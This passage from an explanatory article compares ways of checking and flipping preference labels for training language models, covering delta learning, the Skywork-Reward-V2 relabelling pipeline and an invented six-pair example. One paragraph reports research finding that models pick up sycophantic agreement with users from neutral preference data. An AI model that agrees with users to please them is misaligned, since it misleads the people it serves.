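| Gemma 2, 27B and 9B | +0.33 |
| OLMo 2 preference mixture | +3.18 |

The five single-pair datasets raised the score by 0.55 points on average, about a sixth of the gain from the mixture. Most of that came from one test of instruction following. A larger difference in model size didn't reliably help. With Gemma-2-2B as the trained model, the 4B and 0.6B pair added 1.64 points, while the 32B and 0.6B pair added 0.32. The researchers also trained the model for which the mixture was designed, and they rule out a mismatch between model and data as the explanation.

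The results suggest that a large gap isn't enough if every pair contains the same contrast between two writers. They don't show that delta learning failed in OLMo 3, because these are small models and model size is only a rough guide to quality.

Such pairs can also teach habits unrelated to quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn a tendency to agree with users from neutral preference data. Its experiments include one of OLMo 3's preference datasets. A pair in the right-direction tail may therefore have a correct label and still teach the model something its developers don't want.

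### Rechecking labels that contradict the scorer

Liu and colleagues collected public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual questions, and they had a language model run code. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, they would have checked roughly 100,000. Language models labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

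A reward model trained on the language models' labels then scored the human-checked pairs. A negative gap on one of these probably means that the scorer is wrong, because a person has already verified the label. Liu and colleagues used such pairs to find out what the scorer still had to learn. For each one, they retrieved $k$ similar unchecked pairs for labelling, with

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } M \le 0, \\ \lceil 8\,\sigma(-M) \rceil & \text{if } M > 0. \end{cases}$$

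When a pair's reward gap is positive, the number of new pairs, $k$, is proportional to the pair's gradient weight, apart from rounding. A gap of +1 leads to three new pairs, and a gap of +2 or more leads to one. Every negative gap leads to eight, whether it is −0.1 or −6. The process ran for eight rounds.

The second stage covers tens of millions of pairs and involves no people. If the best reward model from the first stage gives a pair a positive gap, the pipeline keeps the label. Otherwise, the language models judge the pair, again with human-checked examples in their prompts. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provides another check. In total, 26 million pairs passed.

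Liu and colleagues tested the filter by asking people to judge random samples of pairs that different scorers would keep or flip. Most of the audits described earlier did not include this kind of human review.

| Scorer | People agree with the labels it keeps | People agree with its flips |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
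| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Flipping every label that the earlier 8B model rejected would make 43% of those labels wrong. Adding the second earlier model did not help, which we'd expect if the two models make many of the same mistakes.

The 92% in the last row is partly due to very noisy data. If the samples represent the whole collection and the filter rejects 35% of it, people would disagree with about 41% of the original labels. The other rows are consistent with that 41% if each scorer rejects between 34% and 40% of the labels. Flipping labels is much safer at that error rate than at the 10% in the earlier examples.

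The reviewers may also have followed the same guidelines as the annotators whose labels trained the scorers, which would raise agreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences. Because the figures combine all negative gaps, they don't show whether labels in the far tail were wrong more often than the rest.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer than the other reports to isolating the effect of a rule. They cleaned the same data with and without human guidance, and either removed the rejected pairs or flipped them. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score after the eighth round. Without cleaning, the score was 72.2.

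| Treatment of rejected pairs | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Flipped | 83.0 | 74.5 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, flipping beat removal by at least 2 points at every stage with human guidance. Without that guidance, flipping scored lower than removal at seven of the nine stages measured. Yeh and Li's DPO experiments also suggested that flipping needs a good scorer, but removal did better in most of them. Liu and colleagues trained reward models, so the benefit they found from flipping may not carry over to DPO.

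In the final experimental model, adding pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels flipped raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues warn that some of the discarded labels were correct and that they did not examine the discarded pairs thoroughly.

Rechecking labels also helps more when annotators have more guidance and better tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Sending a suspicious pair back to a person may therefore achieve little if that person has no more information than the first annotator.

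### Older rules based on annotators' ratings

Earlier pipelines relied more on annotators. For Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, annotators used a four-level scale to rate how much better the chosen response was than the rejected one. Meta trained on pairs in the top two levels and discarded those with similar responses. Like the DharmaOCR rule, this sets a minimum gap but no maximum, and it has the same weakness. Annotators only rate how much better their chosen response is, so the rating can't be used to detect when they chose the wrong one.

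Nvidia's HelpSteer2, from the same year, instead leaves out the pairs its annotators disagreed on most. This can catch a misclick, because the other annotators' ratings will contradict it. But it also removes pairs like the two answers about the necklace, where people want different things.

### Six pairs under three rules

The following six invented pairs show how the rules differ. Annotators supplied the labels. Scorer A is a general reward model, and scorer B is a small DPO model that wasn't trained on these pairs. For simplicity, both scorers' gaps are on the same scale.

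| Pair | Correct label? | Gap from A | Gap from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The annotator misclicked and chose a useless reply over good advice | No | −6 | −5 |
| 2. The chosen response admits ignorance, and the rejected one is fluent but false | Yes | −5 | +1 |
| 3. The two responses are equally good packing lists | Close call | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4. The chosen response gets a hard sum right, and the rejected one gets it wrong | Yes | +3 | −3 |
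| 5. The chosen response answers the question, and the rejected one repeats a single word | Yes | +7 | +6 |
| 6. The chosen response relies on a web page that doesn't exist, and the rejected one is accurate | No | +3 | +2.5 |

The central-band rule, modelled on P²-DPO, keeps pairs with gaps from −4 to +4. The minimum-gap rule follows DharmaOCR, without its quality thresholds. It labels the higher-scoring response as chosen and keeps the pair if the scores differ by at least 2. The sign rule, which is the first check in the second stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, keeps pairs with positive gaps and sends the rest back for review. Each cell gives the decision with scorer A, then with scorer B.

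| Pair | Central band | Minimum gap | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop, drop | Flip, flip | Send back, send back |
| 2 | Drop, keep | Flip, drop | Send back, keep |
| 3 | Keep, keep | Drop, drop | Send back, keep |
| 4 | Keep, keep | Keep, flip | Keep, send back |
| 5 | Drop, drop | Keep, keep | Keep, keep |
| 6 | Keep, keep | Keep, keep | Keep, keep |

All three rules catch the misclick in pair 1, and the minimum-gap rule corrects it. But it also reverses a correct label in pair 2 with scorer A and in pair 4 with scorer B. The sign rule sends both of these pairs back instead, so a reviewer who checks the facts can keep the correct labels. With scorer A, however, the reviewer also has to look at the packing lists, where neither label is clearly wrong.

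Dropping pair 5 does little harm if the model already avoids loops, but it removes a useful example if the model doesn't. Unlike all three rules, delta learning would keep one packing list from pair 3 and pair it with a much worse one.

No rule catches pair 6, because both scorers make the same mistake as the annotator. A reviewer who tried to open the web page would notice the mistake, but the pair never reaches a reviewer because its gap is positive.
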